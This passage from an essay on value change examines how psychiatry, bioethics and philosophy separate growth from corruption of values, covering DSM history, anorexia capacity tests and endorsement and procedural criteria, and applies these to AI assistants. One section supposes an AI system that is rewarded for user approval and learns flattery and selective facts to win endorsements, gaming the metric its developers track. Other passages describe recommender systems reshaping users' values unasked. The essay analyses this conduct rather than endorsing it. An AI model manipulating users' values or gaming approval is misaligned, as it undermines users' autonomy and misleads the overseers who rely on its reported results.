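Aftab welcomes much of this, but he thinks the formal definition is sloppy. In his view, the DSM uses "dysfunction" in a common-sense way, to mean that something isn't doing what it is supposed to do, judged by everyday expectations. This differs from Wakefield's failure of an evolved mechanism and Boorse's departure from what is typical of the species. He sees two honest ways forward. The committee could spell out the common-sense idea, though it would then have to explain why a scientific manual should rely on it. Or it could drop the word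 "dysfunction" and say that the manual covers states of distress, impairment and harm to others that come to clinicians' attention, call for help and meet a reasonable standard of evidence.

Dropping the word "dysfunction" would end the circular reasoning that Kinghorn describes, but the deviance clause relies on that word. Without it, a committee would need another way to explain why a dissident who distresses the authorities is not a patient, especially if harm to others can bring someone within the manual's scope. Aftab could reply that a vague word never gave dissidents much protection, which is probably true. But then the committee would have to name what the replacement protects, such as political belief, instead of relying on a concept that is supposed to exclude it automatically.

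Others think the plan misses the main problem. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) argues that it largely ignores validity, or whether the diagnoses correspond to anything real. Sears's *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* (October 2026) reports on an editorial that calls for more attention to personal experience, relationships and social context rather than more categories and biological markers.

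### Writing a rule about values

A developer could give an assistant a version of the deviance clause, under which neither a change in someone's religion, politics or sexuality nor a quarrel with their family is in itself evidence of corruption. Grigorenko's case shows that the clause needs strengthening so that any exception requires evidence separate from the new value, such as a new medicine or signs that someone is controlling the person. The person's persistence and objections shouldn't count as evidence. In 1973, opponents of removing homosexuality from the DSM dismissed gay activists as people defensively trying to prove that they were not sick. If protest counts as a symptom, nobody can show that the rule has misjudged them. The strengthened clause would protect the gay man, but it would also protect Bob's conspiracy theories, so a developer would need another way to restrain the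 recommender.

Waiting periods are less useful for judging changes in values than for diagnosing disordered grief. They can stop an assistant from treating a week's enthusiasm as a new identity, but values are supposed to last. After twenty years, Améry's resentment would have passed any threshold, and so would a lifelong commitment to honesty. A change that lasts a long time is serious, but it may be good or bad.

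Small differences in wording can also affect who is diagnosed. As Vacca and colleagues recount, DSM-IV added the word "behaviors" to the criteria for certain sexual disorders, alongside fantasies and urges. Some experts who assessed offenders for the courts took this to mean that a sexual offence was enough for a diagnosis, which the editors had not intended. The *Use of the Manual* chapter warns against mechanical use by people without clinical training and recommends asking relatives and others how a patient is managing, which a chat assistant usually can't do.

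The history of homosexuality in the manual also suggests who should help write the rule. Psychiatrists had studied gay people for decades, but mostly those unhappy enough to seek treatment. A developer would make the same mistake by learning about religious conversion only from people who later regretted it, or only from contented believers. The developer needs to hear from both groups, and from people who considered converting and didn't.

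The association needed 21 years to remove the main diagnosis from the manual and another 14 to remove its replacement. Aftab still finds the process painfully slow, and in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis* (2026) he describes it as a convoluted bureaucracy that runs on an odd mix of tradition and conviction. A company could change an assistant's rule overnight, for better or worse, with no referendum and possibly without telling anyone. The DSM's critics at least had a published text to criticize, so a developer should publish each version of the rule with the reasons for changing it.

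Scale makes mistakes more numerous and harder to escape. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes in values, a therapist who sees 200 such changes in a career will misjudge two of them, while an assistant whose users go through ten million in a year will misjudge 100,000. The therapist's two clients can also seek a second opinion and, judging by the low kappas, have a good chance of getting a different one. Someone who asks the same assistant again will probably get the same answer, and in a field trial that consistency would look like excellent reliability even when the answer is wrong.

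An assistant could even weaken the evidence against the rule it applies. If millions of gay people in 1965 had confided in a patient, friendly assistant that had learned its standards from DSM-I and encouraged them to keep hoping to become straight, some would have stopped hoping anyway. But Spitzer would have had fewer contented gay people to point to in 1973, and fewer activists would have been willing to disrupt a psychiatrists' meeting.

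## Endorsement: does the person stand behind the new value?

Robert Spitzer argued for removing homosexuality from the DSM partly because many gay people were satisfied with their orientation. Most psychiatrists before him had discounted what such people said about themselves. One way to avoid that mistake is to let the person decide whether a change in their values is growth or corruption. The change is growth if they approve of it after thinking it over, and corruption if they don't. Philosophers call this approval reflective endorsement.

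The endorsement test respects a person's autonomy more than any of the other tests. It requires no theory of evolved functions and no settled view of which lives are good. It is also easy to apply, since an assistant can simply ask the person. Anorexia is its hardest case, because patients often approve of the value that is killing them.

### Desires about desires

The test is based on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes.

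Frankfurt illustrated this with drug addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants to act on a different desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts against a will he regards as his own. The willing addict is glad to have the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who has the craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

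He was writing about free will, not about how values should change, but his account extends easily to new values. A new desire is a person's own if they want it to guide what they do. A gambler who hates his betting is like the unwilling addict, while Daniel, who wanted to appreciate jazz before he did, is glad of his new taste. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2016) gives the medical example of a patient who is keen to have a treatment but flees in panic at the sight of the needle.

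Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, so it's unclear why they should have any special authority. If they need approval from a third level, the third level will need approval from a fourth. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning they endorse a desire without reservation and see no reason to question it further. This ends the regress, but many cult members are wholehearted too. Frankfurt also held that it doesn't matter how someone came to have a desire, provided they stand behind it. So a desire would pass his test even if a manipulator had produced both the desire and the person's approval of it.

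Applying the account to values raises another problem. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) argue in *The ability to value* that people can want something while wishing they didn't, but that valuing something already involves thinking it matters. If they are right, asking someone whether she approves of her own value is close to asking whether she holds it, so the test should work much better for cravings than for values.

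### Anorexia and the capacity test

People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict what they eat and fear gaining weight, even when they are dangerously thin. Clinicians often describe the illness as ego-syntonic, meaning patients experience it as part of themselves and approve of it.

The patient's approval matters in law as well as in philosophy. An adult with decision-making capacity can normally refuse treatment, even if they will die without it. In the United States, clinicians usually assess four abilities:

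- understanding the relevant information;
- appreciating that it applies to oneself;
- reasoning with it;
- communicating a choice.

The best-known instrument is a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). England and Wales have a similar test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which a person must be able to understand, retain, and "use or weigh" the relevant information, and communicate a decision. Holroyd's *Clarifying Capacity* notes that the Act forbids inferring incapacity merely from an unwise decision.

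Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and Raymond Fitzpatrick suspected that these tests missed something in anorexia. In a study published in 2006, they interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents, and gave the patients the MacCAT-T and five questionnaires about their symptoms. The patients generally did well on the MacCAT-T. They knew that starvation could kill them, and they could reason about treatment. But in the interviews, some gave death surprisingly little weight. One said she hadn't wanted to die but hadn't minded the idea, because losing weight was the main thing.

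Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, finds this result striking because the MacCAT-T had erred in the other direction in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia. In those studies, it had classified more patients as having limited capacity than methods such as clinical judgement had.

Tan and her co-authors proposed that some of the patients had "pathological values", which come from a mental disorder and not from the person. Such a patient might reason well and still lack the capacity to refuse food, because her reasoning starts from a value that isn't really hers. A sample of ten young patients is too small to show how common this is. But the proposal started an ongoing dispute, because it allows a doctor to set aside a value that the patient sincerely endorses.

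### Do clinicians and tests agree?

The psychiatrist Isis Elzakkers and colleagues later assessed 70 adult women with severe anorexia, who were 27 on average and had been ill for more than eight years. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* (Yager, Gaudiani and Treem, 2022) reports that clinicians judged 46 of the women to have full capacity and 24 to have diminished capacity. On the MacCAT-T, 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity.

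Those totals are nearly the same, but they often count different women. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, reports that clinicians doubted the capacity of 29% of the women who had full capacity on the MacCAT-T, and that 48% of the women whose capacity they doubted had full capacity on that test. These figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.2, about as low as for generalised anxiety disorder in the DSM-5 field trials.

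The assessments did predict outcomes. *Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa*, a review covering the same women's follow-up, reports that those with diminished capacity remained more seriously ill one and two years later and were more likely to need inpatient treatment. In *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021) add that these women had most difficulty with appreciation, and that their appreciation scores stayed lower even when they gained weight.

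Takimoto asked physicians in three countries who treat eating disorders to judge one written case of a patient with anorexia who refused treatment. Those who thought the patient could still decide also said whether they would respect the refusal.

| Country | Full capacity | Diminished, but able to decide | No capacity | Would respect the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (53 physicians) | 6 | 35 | 12 (23%) | 7 of 41 |
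| United Kingdom (85) | 12 | 46 | 27 (32%) | 30 of 58 |
| United States (85) | 13 | 42 | 30 (35%) | 37 of 55 |

The physicians all read the same description, so their disagreement can't come from differences between patients. Of the 154 who thought the patient could decide, 80 would not have respected the decision, because they considered saving the patient's life more important than the patient's considered refusal.

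Among the British and American physicians, 77% of those who judged that the patient lacked capacity considered it important to assess pathological values, compared with 57% of the others. Attention to such values may have led them to find incapacity. Or they may have already decided that the patient must not be allowed to starve, and then used pathological values to explain their finding. The survey results can't show which came first. The samples also may not be typical, since only a quarter of the Japanese physicians replied and a survey company recruited the British and American physicians online.

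### Is the value really hers?

The main reason to think the value belongs to the illness is that the two come and go together. A girl who cared about her friends, her schoolwork and playing the violin begins to starve herself, and thinness comes to matter more to her than any of them. If she recovers, thinness matters less to her. Part of Takimoto's definition of pathological values is that anorexia causes them and recovery can change them.

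Patients often say something similar in retrospect. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. All of them agreed that doctors should override a refusal of treatment if that was necessary to save a patient's life. Many had resisted treatment and were later grateful for it. Several said that a patient who accepts a high risk of death is usually expressing the disorder and not her true view.

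The evidence from timing is weaker than it looks, though, because overvaluing thinness is part of what clinicians mean by anorexia. A woman who gained weight but kept the value might not count as recovered. To avoid making the claim true by definition, researchers would have to measure recovery another way, such as by weight, and then check whether the value had faded. The persistently low appreciation scores van Elburg and colleagues describe suggest that a patient's body can recover before her judgement does.

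A value that began in an illness can also be the person's own. In *The Thin End of the Wedge?*, Tarasenko-Struc gives the example of someone whose obsessive-compulsive disorder leads them to see the value of cleanliness and rigour. A woman who survives cancer may then care less about her career and more about her children. Few people would think her doctors should disregard this priority because a tumour caused it.

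Critics also say the argument is circular. Suppose a doctor says that a patient can't refuse food because her wish to be thin comes from anorexia. If his evidence that she has anorexia is her wish to be thin, he is using the wish to diagnose the disorder that he then uses to discredit the wish. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes this as a real problem in capacity assessments. In Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024), an observer of an English court case recalls that a patient called Pam argued eloquently for her own view and that the psychiatrists struggled to show why she lacked capacity. The observer wondered whether any patient with anorexia could ever pass a capacity assessment.

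A doctor can partly avoid this circular reasoning by using independent evidence, such as a dangerously low weight or signs that starvation has affected the patient's concentration. That evidence shows that she is ill, but it doesn't settle whether the value is her own.

Harcarik and colleagues raise a more general objection. Clinicians who assess capacity aren't supposed to decide which values are correct, and calling a value pathological seems to do that. Holroyd's analysis suggests that existing tests already break this rule to some extent. To understand the relevant information, a patient has to recognise that she is ill, which involves accepting some standard of good health and judging that she falls short of it. So the rule can't be a reason to reject every value judgement in an assessment, but it is still a reason to worry about a test that could disqualify someone for one value alone.

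Many psychiatrists seem willing to take that risk. In a 2008 survey, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of respondents agreed that refusing treatment comes from the influence of anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. They may be right, but experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe on the "true self" suggest that a psychiatrist could sincerely perceive a patient's wish to starve as not really hers because the psychiatrist thinks the wish is terrible.

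### Patients who identify with the illness

The idea of a pathological value is easiest to accept when a healthy person underneath wants something else. Some patients describe themselves this way, as having two minds in one body. For others the boundary is less clear. Mulkerrin, Bamford and Serpell (2016), in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, interviewed eight women with anorexia. All eight described the illness as an expression of their principles, and seven also described it as sabotaging their values. If an assistant asked one of these women whether she stood behind her pursuit of thinness, her answer might depend on which values the conversation had brought to mind.

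Tarasenko-Struc imagines a patient without this ambivalence. E is 34 and has admired thin women since adolescence, above all her mother, whose self-mastery she envied. Thinness gradually became the most important thing in her life, and she gave up tennis, travel and most of her friends. When her doctor warns her that she will probably die within a year without therapy, she accepts the risk because she can't imagine life without anorexia. The value she places on thinness fits what she cared about before she fell ill, so it is hard to call it inauthentic. Tarasenko-Struc concludes that, by the usual principles of medical ethics, doctors may not force-feed her.

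Bioethicists often compare such patients with Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. Doctors generally respect that refusal even if the patient will die. Patients in both groups may understand the facts and have held their values deeply for years. Endorsement therefore can't explain why so many people would treat them differently. The explanation would have to be how the value arose, how much harm it does, or that a religious community shares the Witnesses' value.

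Other proposals for excluding anorexic values tend to exclude too much. Louis Charland and colleagues suggested that anorexia is a "passion", an obsessive emotional state that keeps a person's thinking focused on a fixed idea. But by their own account, ambition and romantic love can be passions too. Jennifer Hawkins would say a patient lacks the capacity to decide if she is making a serious mistake about her own interests and has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Tarasenko-Struc objects that this test could also apply to a nicotine-dependent smoker who firmly refuses help to quit.

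Clinicians disagree about the practical consequences. Yager and colleagues argue that a small number of anorexia patients over 30 who have persisted with good treatment and still have decision-making capacity should be free to stop treatment and accept death. Their critics reply that anorexia remains treatable and that nobody can reliably predict who will recover. The 2026 review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports the view that severe anorexia impairs this capacity, particularly in young patients.

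### Can a clinician simply discuss the patient's values?

If doctors shouldn't overrule a patient's values, perhaps they can work with those values. This approach has succeeded with other conditions. In *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, the philosopher Amanda Evans describes an artist named Diane who stopped taking lithium for bipolar disorder because it dulled her experience of colour. She and her psychiatrist agreed that she could stay off it if a trusted friend watched for signs of mania and prompted her to take a different drug briefly.

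Evans argues that this worked because Diane and her psychiatrist both wanted to control the mania. A patient with entrenched anorexia may not share her clinician's goal. In that case, a clinician who promises to incorporate her values into the treatment has two options. The clinician can discuss the values in the hope of changing them, which Evans regards as manipulation from a position of power. Or the clinician can discuss them with no intention of changing them, which could mean helping the patient pursue goals that may kill her, contrary to the duty of care.

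Supporters of the approach might say that a patient who talks openly about her values for long enough will see for herself that thinness conflicts with the rest of what she wants. Evans replies that this is an empirical prediction, and that the evidence from patients with severe, long-lasting anorexia is against it. She also suspects that many supporters would lose interest in incorporating patients' values if doing so never changed those values.

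Evans seems too quick to treat every attempt to change someone's values as manipulation. A clinician can say openly that she hopes the patient will change her mind, give honest reasons and accept disagreement. But Evans identifies a real problem with the patient's later approval of the change. If the patient comes to reject thinness after months of treatment by people who control her meals and her discharge from hospital, those people have helped produce her endorsement.

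### Assessing the ability to value

Harcarik, Kim and Millum try to assess a patient's ability to use their values without judging the values themselves. They divide this ability into four components, which they illustrate with the decision to get a flu vaccine. A person must have relevant values, such as caring about their own health and their neighbours'. They must also be able to access those values when deciding, reason with them (for example, by weighing health against the inconvenience of a trip to the clinic), and act on the conclusion.

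An illness can damage any of the four. A severely depressed patient may not care whether he lives or dies, and so may have no value to reason from. Someone terrified of needles may lose access to everything else she cares about. A patient with schizophrenia may agree to a pacemaker when a reassuring cardiologist talks to him and refuse it whenever a junior doctor comes to take him to the operating theatre. An addict may decide not to use a drug and then use it.

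The same analysis distinguishes between patients with anorexia who look alike from outside. One patient, whom Harcarik and colleagues quote from earlier research, badly wanted to eat some melon her mother had brought to the hospital, but her hands shook and she couldn't, which was a failure of her ability to act. Another described being caught between a part of her that wanted help and a part that was "screaming at you to run", which Harcarik and colleagues see as a failure of practical reasoning. English courts have often focused on something similar. *Problems of Control* describes a case in which the court found that a woman lacked capacity because an "obsessive fear of weight gain" overpowered all her other thoughts.

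Harcarik and colleagues require an impairment to be substantial, and to result from some dysfunction of the mind or brain, before it can support a finding of incapacity. The patient doesn't need a diagnosis. They call the dysfunction requirement a safeguard, because without it clinicians might mistake unusual values for an inability to value. They apply their account to someone who feels that a healthy leg is not part of his body and wants a surgeon to amputate it. If he has weighed a life of distress against a life without the leg, he is able to value, however strange his choice seems.

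This proposal protects unusual people better than a list of pathological values would. It also explains why the woman with the melon needs help, without implying that she is wrong to care about thinness. But the safeguard depends on the idea of dysfunction, and it is hard to say what has failed. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who helped to develop the four-abilities standard, has asked of any new criterion whether it would correctly identify people with an impairment, avoid labelling others, and give the same result with different assessors. Harcarik and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have such data yet, and warn that it may be hard to tell a patient who lacks a value from one who can't access it.

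E would pass this test of the ability to value, because she has a value, keeps it in mind, reasons from it and acts on it with great determination. Harcarik and colleagues can accept that result, because they are asking whether a patient may make her own decision. Someone who wants to know whether a value is corrupt needs a different test, since a fanatic can have an excellent ability to value.

### The earlier, present and recovered self

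So far, the question has mostly been whether the patient endorses her new value now. But her earlier self would probably have been horrified by it, and she may be horrified again if she recovers. A designer who wants to rely on endorsement has to choose which self's endorsement counts.

One advantage of asking the earlier self is that the change can't have influenced its opinion. If a system asked people in advance what sort of change they would welcome, it would have good evidence about Daniel, who hoped to hear what others heard in jazz. But people can't give informed approval to a value they don't yet understand, and they often resist changes they are later right to welcome. If the gay man's earlier self had held a veto, he could never have outgrown the prejudice he had absorbed.

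The present self knows what it is like to hold the new value and has to live with any interference. It is also the self we normally protect when we respect autonomy. The problem with relying on its judgment, as with Bob, is that the change may also have altered the standards it judges by. E approves of thinness partly because she has stopped caring about the things that would count against it.

Recovered patients have lived with both sets of values, so their testimony deserves weight. One of the women Tan and colleagues interviewed hated to think that people might have let her die just because she had said no. But such testimony comes from a select group. Patients who died can't say whether they would have been grateful, and those who stayed ill or avoided services are less likely to appear in a study. Yager and colleagues accuse their critics of a similar bias, arguing that clinicians remember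 the gratitude of those they saved and may overlook those who suffered through treatment that failed. In one programme they cite, clinicians ended 24% of 109 involuntary treatment orders because the treatment wasn't helping.

Even with complete data, we would still have to decide who counts as recovered. In 1965, some therapists would have said a gay man had recovered if he came to want only women, and he might have sincerely thanked them. A cult could say its converts had recovered from their former blindness. An observer can't know that the later self is the healthy one without already knowing that the second change was growth.

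Diane's agreement suggests a more limited role for the earlier self's judgment. While she was well, she chose a friend and decided what should happen if she became manic. The agreement covered a kind of episode she had already experienced and knew she regretted, and it didn't try to keep her values from ever changing. Few people about to encounter a persuasive new ideology have such experience to draw on. We could also ask what the person would endorse with more knowledge and time to think, but that replaces their actual answer with a prediction.

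### When the system can produce the approval

When a psychiatrist asks a patient whether she stands behind her values, the psychiatrist usually doesn't benefit if she says yes. But an AI system may have helped produce both a person's new value and their endorsement of it, and its developers may have trained it to obtain such endorsements, which changes how much weight the endorsement deserves.

As an invented example, suppose 100 users change their values, and half of the changes are growth and half are corruption. If users endorse 90% of the growth and 30% of the corruption, they endorse 45 cases of growth and 15 of corruption. Growth then makes up 75% of the 60 endorsed changes, compared with half of all changes, so endorsement is useful evidence.

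Now suppose that developers reward the system whenever a user approves of a change. The system learns which arguments, flattery and selective facts make people comfortable with what has happened to them, and users come to endorse 90% of the bad changes too. Users now give 90 approvals, 45 for growth and 45 for corruption, so approval no longer distinguishes the two. But the system appears to have improved to a developer who tracks approval, because the total has risen from 60 to 90.

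This can happen without anyone intending it, just as Bob's recommender system could mislead him without anyone intending it to. A more searching question doesn't remove the problem, because a system that can influence what Bob values can also influence what he thinks about when he reflects. Users may not notice the influence either, since participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

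Endorsement is therefore worth most when the system had little influence over it. A developer could record what users hoped for before a change, or have an independent researcher interview them after they have spent some months away from the system. Neither method is perfect, since a value the system produced may last for years.

When a system gains from a user's approval, his disapproval is more informative than his approval, because he expresses it despite the system's influence. If he says that he hates what he has become, an assistant should take that seriously and help him resist the new desire or find its cause. But disapproval doesn't prove corruption, since much of the unhappiness that psychiatrists once diagnosed as ego-dystonic homosexuality came from other people's prejudice.

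### The six cases

Daniel passes easily. He endorses his love of jazz now, and his earlier self set out in the hope of acquiring it.

Elsa endorses her love of jazz just as sincerely. She can also access the value, reason with it and act on it, so she would pass an assessment of her ability to value once the drugs had worn off. Someone who knew only what she endorses would have no reason to suspect a cult.

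Under the endorsement test, the verdict on the medicated gambler depends on how he feels about his gambling. If he hates it, he is Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and his craving doesn't count as growth. If the drug has also made him enjoy being a gambler, he passes, although the cause is the same and his debts may be larger. An assistant that asked only whether he was happy with his gambling wouldn't learn that a drug had caused it.

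The endorsement test makes its most serious mistake if the woman with anorexia still defends her pursuit of thinness after reflection, because it then counts the change in her values as growth. Asking whether she is able to value gives a better result if she is deeply torn or cannot eat when she wants to, but it does not identify corruption if she resembles E. Asking whether her values are pathological gives the expected result in both cases, but it lets a clinician decide which of her values count.

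That drawback is clearest in the case of the gay man in 1965. The endorsement test protects him as soon as he stops wishing to be straight, even if psychiatrists have not changed their minds. With the concept of a pathological value, a doctor of the time could have dismissed everything the man said in his own defence. While he still wanted to be straight, though, the endorsement test would have classified any growing self-acceptance as corruption.

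Bob approves of his new outlook and would probably say that he has thought about it more carefully than anything else in his life. He has values, reasons from them and acts on them. By this test, the recommender system did not corrupt his values, and his answer could be used as evidence that it helped him grow.

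## The process that brought the change about

Bob's approval of his new outlook is weak evidence because the recommender system helped produce it. To set that approval aside without claiming to know better than Bob what is worth valuing, we can ask how he came by the outlook. Under this procedural test, a change in values is growth if it came about in an acceptable way and corruption if it didn't, whatever the new values are.

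People often judge governments by how they came to power. A party that wins a fair election is entitled to govern even if its policies are bad, and a general who seizes power is not, even if he governs well. The word "legitimate" in the essays on the value change problem comes from political philosophy. In those essays, legitimacy may come in degrees, and some cases may be unclear.

### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

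The essays give two criteria for a legitimate change. Self-determination is how far the person directs the process, and course-correction is the person's continuing ability to slow, stop or redirect it.

Daniel had both. He had dozed off at a concert with a friend who loved jazz, but he suspected he was missing something. He spent several weeks listening to jazz and going to more concerts, though at first he struggled to pay attention. Nobody made him do this, and he could have stopped at any time.

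Elsa may have gone to her first meetings with the cult freely. After that, its members used drugs and psychological techniques that would have worked on her whether or not she wanted them to, so she largely lost the ability to direct or stop what was happening. The essays' objection to how Elsa changed therefore doesn't apply to how Daniel did, and it doesn't depend on whether jazz is worth loving.

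The essays add a third jazz lover, Finley, who had no opinion of jazz until a recommender system suggested a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later Finley was obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Finley never set out to love jazz, and the company designed its system mainly to make money. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes them harder to quit. But nobody drugged or coerced Finley. The essays conclude that the change in Finley was partly legitimate and partly not.

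Most changes in values are probably more like Finley's than like Daniel's or Elsa's. People who move to a new city often come to share their new friends' values without deciding to. If the test required people to plan their changes as Daniel did, it would count much ordinary growth as corruption. But if it ruled out only coercion, it would allow a recommender system to change the values of millions of people in ways they never asked for.

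The test also rules out some changes that most people would welcome. Suppose pressing a button would make everyone oppose war. The test implies that nobody should press it, because the people it changed would have no say. A defender of the test can accept this result by arguing that anyone with such a button might be mistaken about which values are improvements.

### Working towards a value

Daniel's self-determination is hard to explain. He can't have listened to jazz because he loved it, since he didn't love it yet. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls what he was doing aspiration, and argues that approving of a value isn't enough to make someone hold it. For example, a feminist may realise that caring so much about her appearance conflicts with her commitment to equality. She then knows what she ought to value, but she may still care about her appearance as much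 as before.

Callard adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Daniel's love of jazz followed from values he already had, he was only working out their implications, not acquiring a new value. If it didn't follow from them, it seems to be something that happened to him. Callard answers that an aspirant's standard comes from the person he is trying to become. Daniel judges his listening by how a real jazz lover would hear the music, and he understands that standard better as he goes on. She calls his reasons "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something good.

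Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers have enormous effects on a person's values, but typically only if that person takes part in the change. Her account also suggests that an observer could look for signs of aspiration, such as a struggle to stay interested, repeated attempts to get things right, and a wish to be further along.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. Running gradually became easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed, and he came to love it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and only the balance between them changed. This view is more convenient for a test of value change, because a user can easily tell an assistant about such reasons, such as admiring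 a friend's taste. On either view, Daniel acted on his own reasons throughout, whereas the cult's drugs gave Elsa no reasons.

### Can anyone rationally choose a new value?

L. A. Paul is more doubtful about planning such changes. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers a woman who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her. According to the standard theory of rational choice, she should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

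Paul argues that she can't do this, because she can't know what having her own child is like until she has one. Paul compares her to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. However much Mary reads about colour, she doesn't know what it will be like to see red. Parenthood may also replace the woman's deepest preferences with different ones. She therefore has no reasonable value to put into the calculation, and if she decides on this basis, neither having a child nor remaining childless is a rational choice.

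She could estimate the missing figure from other people's experience. Suppose she values a childless life at 20, and learns that 80% of parents rate parenthood at 60 and the rest at −40. The expected value of having a child is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−40) = 40, so by this calculation she should have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several proposals of this kind, along with Paul's reply that someone who decides this way isn't choosing authentically, because the values are not her own. Another difficulty is that the ratings come from people whom parenthood has already changed. The same calculation could favor adopting Bob's new outlook if the ratings came from contented conspiracy theorists.

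Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. A woman can rationally have a child because she wants to find out what parenthood is like and who she would become. Callard objects that this gives her no way to choose between two discoveries, such as becoming a mother and becoming a nun. Callard also thinks Paul makes the decision look too sudden. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that prospective parents imagine and learn about parenthood and spend time with children, so the moment of decision comes partway through a longer change. They can act rationally throughout, although they don't fully understand what they are aiming at.

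The disagreement affects how much consent a procedural test can require. If Paul is right, nobody can give fully informed consent in advance to a deep change in their values, so no new parent's change in values would pass a test that required it. If Callard is right, people can give or withhold consent at many points, and understand more each time. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly suggested approaching such decisions in small, reversible steps, such as by living with someone before marrying them. But cults and recommender systems also change people in small steps, so gradual change is reassuring only if people remain as able to turn back as they were at the start.

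### Preferences about how preferences change

People differ in the kinds of influence they welcome. One person enjoys having enthusiastic friends talk her into things, while another prefers to read alone and decide slowly. Franklin and colleagues call such attitudes "preference-change preferences" and think AI systems should respect them. They distinguish these from meta-preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires. A man may wish he liked exercise and still not want to be hypnotised into liking it.

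Franklin and colleagues also discuss which methods most people have reason to reject. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence undermines people's autonomy because they can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On his account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, but learning and deliberately working on one's character are fine. Some legal bans on manipulative AI rest on a similar idea.

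One way to apply this is to ask users before changing their preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) suggests that if a recommender system could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask whether the user was comfortable with that before showing the item. The paper compares this to warnings from film classification boards. Ashton and Franklin don't want to stop systems from ever changing people's preferences, because some users welcome the change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a system that kept him away from mushroom recipes would leave him stuck with a preference he doesn't want.

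Ashton and Franklin also point out a loophole. A system could first change what kinds of influence a user welcomes and then, with the user's permission, change everything else. Even without such a system, a person's preferences about influence can come from a bad process. After a year in the cult, Elsa might say she had always wanted someone to break down her old self. As with endorsement, what people said before the system had much effect on them is better evidence than what they say afterward, and a developer should be suspicious if they later become more permissive about influence.

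### Preventing growth

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)* describes a second risk, which is that an AI system can also do harm by preventing legitimate value changes. In one example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant chooses whatever best fits the values George already has, he may never encounter anything that could give him new ones. This harm is easy to miss because his values would look stable, even though they might have changed a great deal without the assistant.

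Several philosophical traditions give reasons to count obstructing a change in values as a harm. John Stuart Mill observed that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, and concluded that they need room to change their minds. But a person can prevent a change without obstructing it, as when a sister talks her brother out of joining a cult by giving him reasons. If she locks him in his room instead, she has taken over the process herself, and the procedural test counts against her too.

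Simple measurements can narrow people's values without restricting their freedom. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, on holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when their fitness trackers showed they had not met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. He defines value capture as happening when someone has rich or still-developing values, an institution or device offers a simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate the person's decisions without being adjusted.

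He takes a larger example from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career, because some schools specialised in research and others in corporate law or activism. After the rankings began, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

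Value capture is awkward for a procedural test because people often choose it. They buy a fitness tracker because the score will motivate them, and they can take it off at any time. Nguyen once argued that capture violates people's autonomy, but he dropped that version because even very autonomous people get many of their values from others. He now says the main problem is that captured values fit people poorly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He flourished once he began looking for elegant climbs instead. Someone who lets a ready-made score decide what matters doesn't make such adjustments.

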